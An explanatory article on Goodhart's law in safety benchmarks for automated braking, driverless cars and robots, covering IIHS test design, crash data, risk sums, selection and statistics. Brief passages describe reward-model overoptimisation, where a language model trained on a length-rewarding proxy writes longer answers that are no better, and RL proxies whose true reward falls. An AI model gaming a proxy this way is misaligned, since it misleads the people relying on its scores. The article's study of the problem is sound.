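# Goodhart's law in safety tests for self-driving vehicles and robots: when test scenarios stop representing real risk

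## Safety benchmarks, operational risk and Goodhart's law

Rating bodies, regulators and engineers judge self-driving vehicles and robots partly by testing them. A *safety benchmark* is a fixed set of test scenarios with a scoring rule, used to judge or compare the safety of systems. A *scenario* is a situation that the system must handle, such as a pedestrian crossing at night in front of a car travelling at 25 mph. The score is a *proxy*, a substitute for a quantity that is harder to measure. Here that quantity is *operational risk*, the expected harm a system causes per mile or hour of actual use. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measured once people optimise for it.

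### One test and its points

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tests *automatic emergency braking* (AEB), which brakes a car without the driver when a crash is imminent. Under IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025), a technician drives a new car at 50 km/h (31 mph) towards the back of a soft dummy car standing in the lane and does not touch the brake. The test takes place in the daytime on dry, straight, flat asphalt, with no rain, snow or fog and nothing else within 3 metres of either side of the car's path.

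IIHS averages the car's speed reduction before impact over three valid runs, counting a car that stops before impact as having lost all its speed. An average reduction of 39 to 48 km/h earns one point, 49 to 58 earns two, and the scale goes up to four. A car that slows by less than 39 km/h earns no braking points and gets no braking test at 60 or 70 km/h. IIHS repeats the runs with the dummy off-centre, and again with a dummy motorcycle. It also gives points for a warning at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact, including in runs toward a real semitrailer, where the technician steers away. Braking makes up two-thirds of the maximum score and warnings one-third, according to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*. The maximum is 54 points, and a car needs 49 for the top rating.

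A buyer can infer from a high score that the car brakes well for stationary dummies on a dry road in daylight. Inferring how it will perform in real crashes takes more steps, partly because points are not proportional to harm. A car that slows from 50 to 12 km/h before it hits the dummy earns no braking points, although it has lost about 94 percent of its kinetic energy.

Then there is the choice of situations. From 2013 to 2022 IIHS ran an easier version of the test, with a dummy passenger car and speeds of only 12 and 25 mph. David Kidd, a scientist at IIHS, compared that version with federal records of rear-end crashes from 2016 to 2019. As IIHS (2022) reported, roughly 80 percent of the police-reported crashes had the test's basic layout, a vehicle going straight into a stopped or slower one. But only about 3 percent had that layout and also happened on a road with a speed limit of 25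 mph or less. For fatal crashes the figure was 1 percent. (The databases do not include crash speeds, so Kidd used the posted limit, itself a proxy. He checked it against the data recorders of crashed cars, which had been travelling on average 2 mph below the limit.)

The old test was still useful. In IIHS research runs, the systems that did best at 12 and 25 mph also did best at higher speeds, and studies had found that cars with AEB had 34 to 50 percent fewer police-reported front-to-rear crashes than similar cars without it. Kidd complained only that IIHS could not tell from the test how well a *particular* system performed at the speeds where most of the crashes happen.

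### Risk as a sum

*Exposure* is how often a system meets a given kind of situation in actual use. With it, one can write operational risk as a sum over situations:

R = Σᵢ eᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

Here eᵢ is the exposure to situation i per mile or per hour, pᵢ is the probability that the system fails in that situation, and sᵢ is the average severity of the harm when it fails.

In an invented example, a car driving a million miles comes up behind a stopped car on a 25-mph street 10,000 times. It fails once in 100,000 such encounters and does one unit of harm per failure, so these encounters contribute 0.1 units of expected harm. The car also comes up behind a stopped motorcycle on a dark 55-mph road 50 times, fails once in 1,000 such encounters, and does 100 units of harm per failure, which contributes 5 units. Halving the failure rate on the slow street would cut the total risk by about 1 percent,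 while halving it on the dark road would cut the total nearly in half.

In Kidd's data, about half of the nonfatal rear-end crashes happened on roads with limits of 35 to 45 mph, but nearly 70 percent of the fatal ones happened where the limit was 55 mph or higher. The struck vehicle was a motorcycle or a medium or heavy truck in a small portion of nonfatal crashes and in more than 40 percent of fatal ones. A test designer who weights scenarios by crash counts alone will therefore get a different test from one who weights them by deaths. A scenario's share of crashes also doesn't measure exposure, because it depends on both how often drivers encounter the scenario and how often they fail to avoid a crash. A crash database doesn't show how many drivers came up behind a stopped motorcycle and braked in time.

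The sum runs over the system's *operational design domain*, the roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s *Road Vehicles* specification for such domains treats the domain of a fully automated vehicle as unlimited. Less automated systems have limited domains, and the same software has a different operational risk in different domains. AEB works in ordinary cars that go nearly everywhere, and IIHS notes that its benefits are smaller on wet or snowy roads, when a vehicle is turning or changing lanes, and where the speed limit is 70 mph or more. Tests on a dry, straight track include none of these conditions.

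A benchmark score is also a weighted sum, with points as the weights. In the current IIHS test, a vehicle can earn up to 24 points with the dummy car, 24 with the dummy motorcycle and 6 with the semitrailer. Such a score would follow operational risk closely if the points were proportional to exposure times severity and if performance in the tested scenarios carried over to untested ones. ISO's *Road vehicles* standard on scenario evaluation lists frequency and criticality, which are close to exposure and severity, among its criteria for assessing test cases.

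AI benchmarks in general tend to omit the weights. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, many of them for language models, and found that 79 percent relied mainly or wholly on pass and fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity. One remedy they propose is to multiply each failure rate by how often that kind of case occurs in real use, which corresponds to the first two factors in each term of the sum.

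### Who relies on the scores

To earn the IIHS Top Safety Pick+ award for 2014, a car had to pass the old braking test. From 2017, even the lesser award required one of the two higher grades. IIHS and the federal road-safety regulator also brokered a voluntary commitment on AEB with 20 manufacturers, which required the same level of performance. The test therefore influenced which cars people bought, how manufacturers designed them, and an agreement that partly served as regulation.

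Scores have similar uses elsewhere in AI. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, describe developers who run benchmarks throughout development to track a model's progress, and researchers who treat the best score on a benchmark as the state of the art. Eriksson and colleagues also expect benchmarks to inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems.

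These uses involve very different amounts of optimisation. A single buyer who looks up a rating doesn't change the car, but a developer who runs the test every night and keeps the highest-scoring version of the software is optimising directly for the score, whether or not anyone thinks of it that way.

High scores for nearly every system do not by themselves mean that the pressure has done damage. By May 2022, about 85 percent of the 2022 models that IIHS had evaluated held the top grade. This is *saturation*, when nearly all systems get the top score and the test no longer distinguishes between them. IIHS's *Original front crash prevention* recounts that IIHS stopped running the test at the end of that year and launched the harder one in 2024. But a test can saturate because the systems really have improved, as IIHS had wanted.

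### Where the law comes from

Goodhart's law began as an aside about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not steer it directly, so many targeted a monetary aggregate, a measure of the money in the economy such as cash plus bank deposits. Britain adopted a new system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". The chapter reprints a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia credits that paper with the first reference to the law.

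Goodhart's wording was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this before dividing the law into four variants. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned piece on a central-banking blog, gives a first-person account of the remark. The writer, apparently Goodhart, calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

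With driving tests, as with monetary targets, it is hard to show that targeting a measure made it less reliable. By 1975 the old relationships between money and incomes had broken down in many countries. An oil shock, a property boom and bust and a jump in inflation could explain some of that without Goodhart's law. But Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the monetary aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. This contrast with the other aggregates is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that targeting was a cause. Each country had tended to pick the aggregate with the steadiest record so far, and a series picked for its good record will often look worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to it.

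The version most people know came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) dealt with the auditing of British universities. She wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Manheim, *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, 2020). Her wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's but also more sweeping, since Goodhart described a tendency.

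### Mismatch, tuning and drift

A score can fail to represent risk even when no one is targeting it, so it helps to distinguish three causes. Manheim draws much the same distinctions for metrics in general.

*Initial mismatch* means that the scenarios did not represent operational risk when the test was written. IIHS ran its old test at 25 mph and below, while most fatal rear-end crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or higher, a gap that existed without anyone gaming the test.

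*Tuning to the test* means improving a system on the tested scenarios without improving it as much elsewhere, or while making it worse elsewhere. Suppose engineers are building a robot arm that clears tables. Their benchmark always uses the same six cups, and they keep whichever version of the software drops the fewest. The arm may become excellent at handling those six cups but no better, or even worse, at handling a customer's wine glasses.

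Crash testing may offer a real example of Goodhart's law. For years, IIHS ran one of its frontal crash tests with a single dummy, in the driver's seat. Every vehicle now earns a good rating in that version, but according to IIHS's *About our tests*, some of the advances that protect people in front never reached the back seat. Manufacturers seem to have tuned their vehicles to the test, though they might have neglected the back seat anyway.

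*Drift* means that operational risk changes while the test stays the same. Suppose a delivery robot passes a test with pedestrians only, and two years later the city allows electric scooters on the pavements where it works. The robot and its score haven't changed, but the score doesn't account for a hazard that is now common.

A mismatched test gives the terms of the sum the wrong weights from the start. Tuning lowers the failure probability pᵢ in the tested situations but leaves it unchanged, or raises it, in the others. Drift changes the exposures or severities, or adds a situation that the test's designers did not anticipate.

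These problems need different repairs. To fix a mismatch, testers need better data on traffic and crashes, and then new scenarios or new weights, which is roughly what IIHS did after Kidd's study. That will not stop tuning for long if developers can read the new scenarios too. Against tuning, Manheim suggests secrecy, random variation and choosing the measure after the fact. IIHS already uses a little randomness by drawing lots to decide whether the off-centre dummy stands to the left or the right. Secrecy gives manufacturers and the public less reason to trust a test, because they cannot inspect it, and it does not correct scenarios that were wrong to begin with. To deal with drift, somebody has to keep monitoring the roads and revise the test on a schedule, which makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

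The causes also interact, because tuning a system to the test does harm only where the score already fails to reflect risk. If the tested scenarios covered all operational risk with the right weights, engineers who tuned a system to the test would make it safer.

### Telling the causes apart

IIHS also ran research trials with unusual targets, described in *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*. The cars gave a warning in about 9 out of 10 trials with the standard dummy car but in only about 7 out of 10 with dummy motorcycles. Engineers may have tuned their systems to the car-shaped target that earned points at the time, or motorcycles may just be harder to detect. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how the gap changed as manufacturers worked on their scores.

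It also matters whether the machine's actions affect what happens next in the test. In *open-loop* evaluation, the software receives recorded sensor data and proposes a plan, which evaluators score, but the plan doesn't change what the software sees next. In *closed-loop* evaluation, a simulator or a real machine carries out the plan and feeds the result back, so a car that strays half a metre to the left has to continue from there. The IIHS track test is closed-loop. Open-loop tests are easier to run on large amounts of recorded driving, but small errors cannot build up in them, so a system that would never recover from a mistake can still score well.

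Evidence about these tests differs in whether it shows only a mismatch between score and risk, or also that optimisation caused it. Theorists can work out when a rising score is compatible with rising risk, but not whether this has happened in practice. Researchers can measure a mismatch by comparing track tests with crash records, or scenario sets with recorded traffic, though a single comparison will not tell them when it arose. Experiments on driving and robot benchmarks come closest to identifying a cause, because the experimenter can vary how hard a system is optimised while keeping the test fixed. Crash rates from deployed fleets are the nearest thing to a direct measurement of operational risk, and a report on a single incident can reveal a situation that no scenario covered. Neither helps much in identifying the cause unless somebody also knows what the developer was optimising for.

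## Theory of how a score can improve while risk grows

Suppose a car maker has written two versions of its driving software and uses a benchmark to choose between them. In use, the car meets three dangerous situations: a car stopped in its lane, a pedestrian in the dark, and an obstacle half hidden behind a parked van. The benchmark covers only the first two. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Severity | Benchmark weight | Failure probability, version 1 | Failure probability, version 2 |
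| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped car | 100 | 1 | 90% | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Pedestrian in the dark | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| Half-hidden obstacle | 2 | 10 | 0% | 0.100 | 0.150 |

The benchmark score is the weighted share of passes. For version 1 it is 0.9 × 0.990 + 0.1 × 0.950 = 0.986, and for version 2 it is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.940 = 0.993. Operational risk is encounters times failure probability times severity, summed over all three situations. In units of harm per million miles:

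Version 1: (100 × 0.010 × 1) + (10 × 0.050 × 10) + (2 × 0.100 × 10) = 1.0 + 5.0 + 2.0 = 8.0

Version 2: (100 × 0.001 × 1) + (10 × 0.060 × 10) + (2 × 0.150 × 10) = 0.1 + 6.0 + 3.0 = 9.1

The score rises from 98.6 to 99.3 percent while the risk rises from 8.0 to 9.1. Version 2 fails a tenth as often with stopped cars, which reduces harm by 0.9 units. Its slightly worse handling of pedestrians adds 1.0 units, and its worse handling of half-hidden obstacles adds another 1.0. The car maker could truthfully announce that its failure rate on the benchmark had halved.

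Now suppose people start walking more at night, and the car meets 20 pedestrians in the dark per million miles instead of 10. Version 2's risk rises to 0.1 + 12.0 + 3.0 = 15.1. Its score is still 99.3 percent, because neither the software nor the test has changed.

The benchmark's weights were wrong from the start, which is initial mismatch, and the extra pedestrians are drift. Most of the theory of Goodhart's law concerns the step in between, when someone chose version 2 because it scored higher.

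### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. Their examples are school tests and wind speeds, but each of the four has an equivalent in driving or robotics.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from error in the measure. If a team tests fifty versions of its software and keeps the one with the highest score, that version is probably good, but it was probably also lucky. For example, a dummy pedestrian may have happened to stand out well against the background. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

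In *extremal Goodhart*, selection pushes systems into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary cars, those that brake earlier may well crash less. But if a developer keeps selecting for early braking, the result may be a car that brakes for shadows and is hit from behind. The developer's model may have been too simple and fitted only ordinary cars, or the relationship may really be different at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, notes that the change can be sharp, which makes this variant harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

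*Causal Goodhart* arises when someone intervenes on a measure that was only correlated with the goal. Suppose cars that recognise the test dummy well also tend to recognise real pedestrians, because both depend on a good camera. Fitting a better camera improves both, but training the software on photographs of the dummy improves only the score. Once every car has the better camera, the score can also become less informative, because the remaining differences come from other things, which may have little to do with pedestrians. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this effect for shared causes in general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained on a proxy that rewards length will write longer answers that are no better.

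*Adversarial Goodhart* involves a second party with its own goals. For example, a warehouse owner might pay a robot supplier a bonus for every month without a recorded collision, and the supplier might respond by raising the contact force needed for the robot to record a collision. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. They distinguish it from cases where nobody offers an incentive but a party acts on its knowledge of which measure the regulator will use.

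The variants often occur together. The engineer who trains on photographs of the dummy may also keep the luckiest of fifty versions.

### How much of a lead is error

For the regressional variant, we can calculate how much of a high score to believe. Let S = T + E be a version's score, where T is its true safety and E is the error in the score. Suppose that across all the versions a team might build, T and E are independent and normally distributed, T with mean μ and variance a, and E with mean 0 and variance b.

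To predict T from S, look for a number k such that the remainder, T − kS, has no correlation with S:

Cov(T − kS, S) = a − k(a + b) = 0, so k = a / (a + b)

For jointly normal quantities, zero correlation implies independence. Knowing S therefore tells the team nothing about the remainder, and the expected true safety of a version that scored s is

E[T | S = s] = μ + [a / (a + b)] × (s − μ)

The fraction a / (a + b) is the *shrinkage factor*. It is one half when true safety and error have equal variances. A version that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point safer than average, and the other point is error. Symmetry gives the same answer, because T and E are interchangeable when their variances are equal, so each accounts for half the lead on average.

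Testing more versions yields a safer car, but it also widens the gap between the highest-scoring version's score and its true safety. If true safety and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of 10 versions will score about 2.2 points above average and be about 1.1 points safer than average. The highest-scoring of 100 will score about 3.5 points above average and be about 1.8 points safer.

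For this reason, the forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart is only irreducible error and beside the point of the law, which suggests something going unexpectedly wrong. The post allows that people may underestimate how much error remains when a correlation is high. *Embedded Agency* also treats this variant as the easiest to correct, since Bayes' rule gives the correction, but applying it requires an estimate of b. Repeating the same test runs shows the noise between runs but not the error from choosing those scenarios instead of others.

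The formula also assumes that error is independent of true safety. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. If c is the covariance between true safety and error, the factor becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), which reduces to the earlier one when c is zero. When c is below −a, the factor is negative and a higher score predicts lower safety. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less safety. Such a covariance could arise if engineers raised some versions' scores by diverting time from untested situations.

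The factor cannot become negative if true safety varies more than error does, which is the condition Majka and El-Mhamdi assume. Under this condition, true safety keeps improving as selection gets stricter, even though its correlation with the score shrinks towards zero among the top scorers. They call this "benign" Goodhart.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Heavy-tailed* distributions, such as power laws, produce extreme values much more often than normal distributions do. In a simulator, for example, most versions of the software might get scores that are accurate to within a point, while a few gain thirty points by exploiting a flaw in how the simulator registers collisions. A team that picks the best of 10 versions will probably never see one of those few, but a team that searches through 100,000 will almost certainly pick one.

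El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens to the true goal as selection on a measure becomes stricter. When the measure's error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law has a very weak effect, because the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates fades extremely slowly. When the goal has a fixed maximum and the error follows an exponential distribution, performance on the true goal improves for a while and then levels off. When the error follows a power law instead, performance rises, peaks and then falls, until under very strict selection the chosen system is on average no better than one picked at random.

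When a power-law error exceeds a large value, the excess tends to be proportional to that value. A candidate with poor true performance needs a larger error to reach the cut-off, so if it passes, it tends to overshoot by more. Among candidates that pass a high cut-off, a higher score therefore tends to go with slightly worse true performance. As the cut-off rises, differences in true performance become tiny compared with the error needed to reach it, until good candidates are barely more likely to pass than poor ones.

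As a rough guide for cases like this, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if the measure and the goal have a 0.99 correlation, keeping fewer than the top 14 percent of candidates may be counterproductive. Safely choosing the top 1 percent requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures depend on the shape of the tail of the error distribution, so they should not be a concern when errors are close to normal.

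If the error is independent of the goal, heavy tails can remove the benefit of selection, but in the long run they do no further harm. The expected goal can become arbitrarily bad only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors and the expected goal falls without limit as selection increases. In driving, this would mean that the least safe versions were also the most likely to get scores that greatly overstated their safety.

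They argue that systems that change their surroundings are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, since tests on fixed data cannot include the change. In one simulation, they drew 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user who grows attached to whatever the algorithm has already shown. The measure used to compare the algorithms underestimated that attachment, though it had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value. The algorithm that scored highest on this measure had a true value of 986, while the best of the 100,000 had a true value of 56,539. They call the example suggestive, not compelling. Something similar could happen on roads if pedestrians learned that driverless cars always stop and began to step out in front of them. Recordings made before the cars arrived would not contain this behavior.

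This theory does not show how heavy the tails of real driving scores are. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring the tails of real metrics as future work.

### When more optimisation starts to hurt

A developer can also improve one system step by step instead of choosing among finished ones. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which is usually a proxy for what the designers want. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often optimising the proxy harder eventually reduces the true reward.

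Karwowski and colleagues used small artificial worlds, including grids, a grid with a cliff along one edge, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. In each world they drew a true reward and a second, unrelated reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They optimised each proxy increasingly hard and tracked the true reward, which rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it does not estimate how often the same thing would happen in driving software.

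Their explanation is geometric. One can describe a way of behaving by how often it takes each action in each state, and both the proxy and the true reward are weighted sums of those frequencies. Each reward therefore has a direction in which it increases fastest. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy's direction almost always improves the true reward at first. But the achievable frequencies have limits. When the optimiser reaches one, it has to follow the boundary, and the direction along it that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

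A team with limited time can run into the same problem. Suppose it spends a share x of its time on tested situations and a share y on untested ones, with x + y at most 1. If the score is 0.9x + 0.1y and safety is 0.2x + 0.8y, the directions that increase each one fastest are about 70 degrees apart. A team that starts at x = y = 0 and raises the score as fast as it can runs out of time at x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, with a score of 0.82 and safety of 0.26. Moving the last tenth of its time to tested situations then raises the score to 0.90 but lowers safety to 0.20.

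Karwowski and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall but gives up some proxy reward. A developer who follows such a rule has to accept a lower score than competitors who keep optimizing.

### When an imperfect test still improves safety

A flawed test does not necessarily make cars more dangerous. In about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward never fell after a peak. When errors are normally distributed and independent, choosing the higher score always raises expected safety. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that if good performance has a heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes an excellent guide among the highest scores, because an extreme score then usually reflects an extremely good system.

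A car's total risk is a sum over driving situations, so tuning makes the car safer whenever it prevents more harm in some situations than it adds in others. If the engineers in the opening example had fixed the stopped-car problem and changed nothing else, risk would have dropped from 8.0 to 7.1, even with the benchmark's poor weights. Risk would still have fallen if the fix had added less than 0.9 units elsewhere.

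Braking software that gets better at spotting stopped cars may well get better at spotting pedestrians too, since both tasks rely on the same sensors. A critic of a benchmark therefore has to give a reason to expect a trade-off between tested and untested situations, such as limited engineering time or a single sensitivity setting that helps in one situation and hurts in another. A defender needs separate evidence that untested performance held steady, because the score doesn't measure it.

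### Reweighting the results

If the weights are wrong, one can change them. In the example, exposure times severity is 100 × 1 = 100 for stopped cars and 10 × 10 = 100 for pedestrians in the dark, so the two tested situations should count equally, not 90 to 10. With equal weights, version 1 has a risk of 1.0 + 5.0 = 6.0 and version 2 has 0.1 + 6.0 = 6.1, which reverses their ranking.

The reversal is narrow. If the severity of hitting a pedestrian were 8 instead of 10, the totals would be 5.0 and 4.9, and version 2 would again rank better. The failure probabilities are also uncertain. Testers would need about 4,000 runs of each version before an observed difference between failure rates of 5 and 6 percent stood out clearly from chance.

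In *importance weighting*, testers multiply each test result by the ratio of how often its situation occurs in use to how often it occurs in the test. They can then run rare, dangerous situations as often as they like and correct for it afterwards. But when a situation has only a few tests, each one carries a large weight and the estimate becomes erratic.

Reweighting cannot account for a situation with no tests, because the ratio's denominator is zero and there is no test result to multiply. Half-hidden obstacles could contribute anywhere from 0 units of risk, if version 2 never failed, to 20 units, if it always did. The reweighted benchmark can therefore show only that version 2's total risk is between 6.1 and 26.1 units.

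*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses a related method to avoid a fixed list of scenarios, which it says leads to overfitting and false confidence. The method searches a simulator for failures and tracks how probable each one is under a statistical model of normal traffic. Plain random simulation would need about 100 million runs to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 10 percent. The method instead splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps, each a little closer to danger than the last, and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. For OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, the paper estimates one failure per 1,250 miles of highway driving, using about a hundredth of the usual number of simulations. The estimate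 is only as good as the traffic model, and the method can't test hazards that the model never generates.

Yu and colleagues also multiply their reweighted failure rates for language models by severity. In their copyright example, a model failed 0.6 percent of the relevant tests, and about 1 percent of real conversations contained attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They combine these figures with estimates of the share of infringements that lead to legal action, yearly traffic on a medium-sized platform and typical damages, and arrive at a liability of around $10,000 a year.

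Yu and colleagues had no figure for how many of those attempts concern copyright, so they used the rate for attempts of every kind and present the result only as an order of magnitude. Errors in the factors also multiply, so if three factors are each 3 times their true value, the answer is 27 times too high. Yu and colleagues also discuss the criticism that such estimates suit AI poorly because its failures often come from interactions between people and systems. They reply that nuclear and aviation engineers face the same difficulty and still use rough estimates to find the largest risks, adding safety margins and other kinds of analysis.

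### Testing in proportion to use

Software engineers dealt with this problem long before anyone sold driverless rides. They use the term *operational profile* for the probability distribution of the inputs that a program will receive in actual use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, carry the idea over to driving. They divide an operational design domain into classes of scenario and write the probability of failure in a randomly encountered scenario as

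θ = Σᵢ θᵢ × Opᵢ

where Opᵢ is the share of class i in actual use and θᵢ is the probability of failure within that class. This is close to the sum for risk, without the severities. If one class has no tests, its θᵢ is unknown and so is the total, however many tests the other classes get. A tester who reports that the scenarios cover every item on some checklist has still not produced an estimate of θ.

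The profile also affects which faults are worth fixing. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1980 study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Over 50 years, fixing a hundred of these would prevent about one failure, while fixing a single bug that causes a failure every 5 years would prevent about ten. Engineers who are rewarded for the number of distinct faults they find with a scenario generator could therefore spend months on work that has almost no effect on safety.

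Adams's finding needs some adjustment for cars, because rarity alone isn't a reason to ignore a fault. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of operation would appear about twice a year in a fleet of 10,000 vehicles running around the clock, and one of those failures could kill someone.

Zhao and colleagues then compare two ways of spending a testing budget. In mile-based testing, the car encounters scenarios at random from the operational profile as it drives. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose classes of scenarios and divide the tests among them. Suppose engineers divide 1,000 tests equally among 100 classes, so each class gets 10, and a single fault sits in one class. If that class makes up 0.1 percent of real driving, mile-based testing would test it about once, so scenario-based testing is more likely to find the fault. If the class makes up 20 percent of real driving, mile-based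 testing would test it about 200 times and is the better method. Neither method is better in general, but car makers have largely moved to scenario-based testing because driving enough miles is expensive and dangerous.

### What a run of passes can show

How much does a perfect record prove? If a system fails each independent test with probability θ, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms: n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is about −θ, so

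θ ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. Three hundred clean runs give a bound of 1 percent, and 3,000 give 0.1 percent. By the same arithmetic, showing that a vehicle has a low crash rate per mile takes millions or billions of test miles, which is why car makers look for alternatives.

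The approximation fails for very small numbers of tests, but the exact formula still works. Three clean runs, the number IIHS averages for each braking result, rule out only failure rates above 63 percent. Engineers who know that a car's brakes behave almost identically from run to run have grounds for confidence beyond the number of clean runs.

The bound holds only for situations drawn the same way as the tests. Three hundred passes with stopped cars in daylight do not limit how often the system could fail with pedestrians at night. Running the same 30 scenarios a hundred times each is not equivalent to 3,000 independent tests of driving, because after the first few repeats the tester learns little about any other scenario. If the engineers change the software, the earlier passes are results for a different system.

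Picking the best of several versions also undermines the bound. A version with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If a team tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one gets a perfect record is nearly two in three. The team can't use that record alone to claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, even if every test was run fairly and honestly. To get a valid bound, it would have to test the chosen version again on fresh scenarios.

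### Checking a simulator against the road

Most tests on this scale run in simulators, so the count applies to the simulated world. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called *risk estimation fidelity*. A simulator meets the standard if, at a chosen confidence level, the failure rate estimated from simulated tests is within a chosen distance of the rate estimated from real ones.

In an invented example, near misses count as failures, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence level is 95 percent. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on real roads, a rate of 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 in the simulator, a rate of 2.25 percent. Allowing for chance in both samples, the probability that the two rates agree within the tolerance is about 83 percent, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises the probability only to 91 percent, because more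 simulation reduces random error but not the simulator's bias. After the engineers improve the simulator, the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, and the simulator just passes.

A simulator's failure rate can match the real one even when the failures are different. A simulator that produced too many near misses with cyclists and too few with trucks could pass this check and still mislead anyone deciding what to fix. For rare events such as fatal crashes, a few hundred real scenarios will usually contain no failures, and a simulator that also shows none will match them whether or not it is accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They want testers to combine the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physics and to repeat it as data from deployed cars come in. Repeating it with new data also matters because engineers who keep adjusting a simulator until it matches the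 same 500 road scenarios are tuning it to those scenarios in particular.

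## Automated braking: track tests compared with crash records

Test scores for AEB can be compared fairly directly with harm on the road. IIHS has published track results for it since 2013, and police in many American states have reported large numbers of crashes by cars with and without it.

### The first IIHS test

According to its 2013 protocol, IIHS designed its first AEB test to check whether a car had a system that performed about as well as those that earlier studies had linked to fewer collisions.

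Test runs at 12 and 25 mph were enough to distinguish between vehicles while few cars had automatic emergency braking (AEB). But by the time IIHS dropped the test at the end of 2022, every vehicle it tested was earning the top rating, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025).

*Improving the safety relevance of front crash prevention testing programs* (Kidd, 2022) prompted the replacement. The study used two federal databases, a national sample of police reports weighted to represent about 6.7 million rear-end crashes and a count of fatal crashes that included 4,285 rear-end ones. Only 3 percent of all rear-end crashes matched the old test in both layout and speed limit. On roads with limits of 35 to 45 mph, crashes with the same layout made up 36 percent of all rear-end crashes and 11 percent of fatal ones.

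Raising the test speed would therefore make the test relevant to about ten times as many crashes but still leave out most of the fatal ones. The vehicle in front was a medium or heavy truck in 32 percent of fatal rear-end crashes and a motorcycle in 11 percent. Kidd also found that 14 percent of rear-end crashes had at least one feature, such as a wet road, that earlier research had linked to weaker AEB performance.

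The main weakness of the 3 percent estimate is that it uses speed limits in place of actual speeds. Rolling into a traffic queue at 10 mph on a 45-mph road counts as a 45-mph crash. Kidd's check against crashed cars' data recorders only partly resolves this problem. IIHS explains that the recorders came from crashes after which at least one vehicle needed towing, so the sample leaves out many minor collisions. An average close to the limit could also hide large errors in both directions. The share of rear-end crashes that happen at 25 mph or less could therefore be well above 3 percent.

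### Crash reductions too large for the test to explain

AEB has reduced rear-end crashes by a measured 34 to 50 percent. If it worked only in the tested conditions, and those conditions covered 3 percent of rear-end crashes, it could prevent at most 3 percent of them. IIHS concludes in its current protocol that existing systems also prevent crashes outside the tested scenarios.

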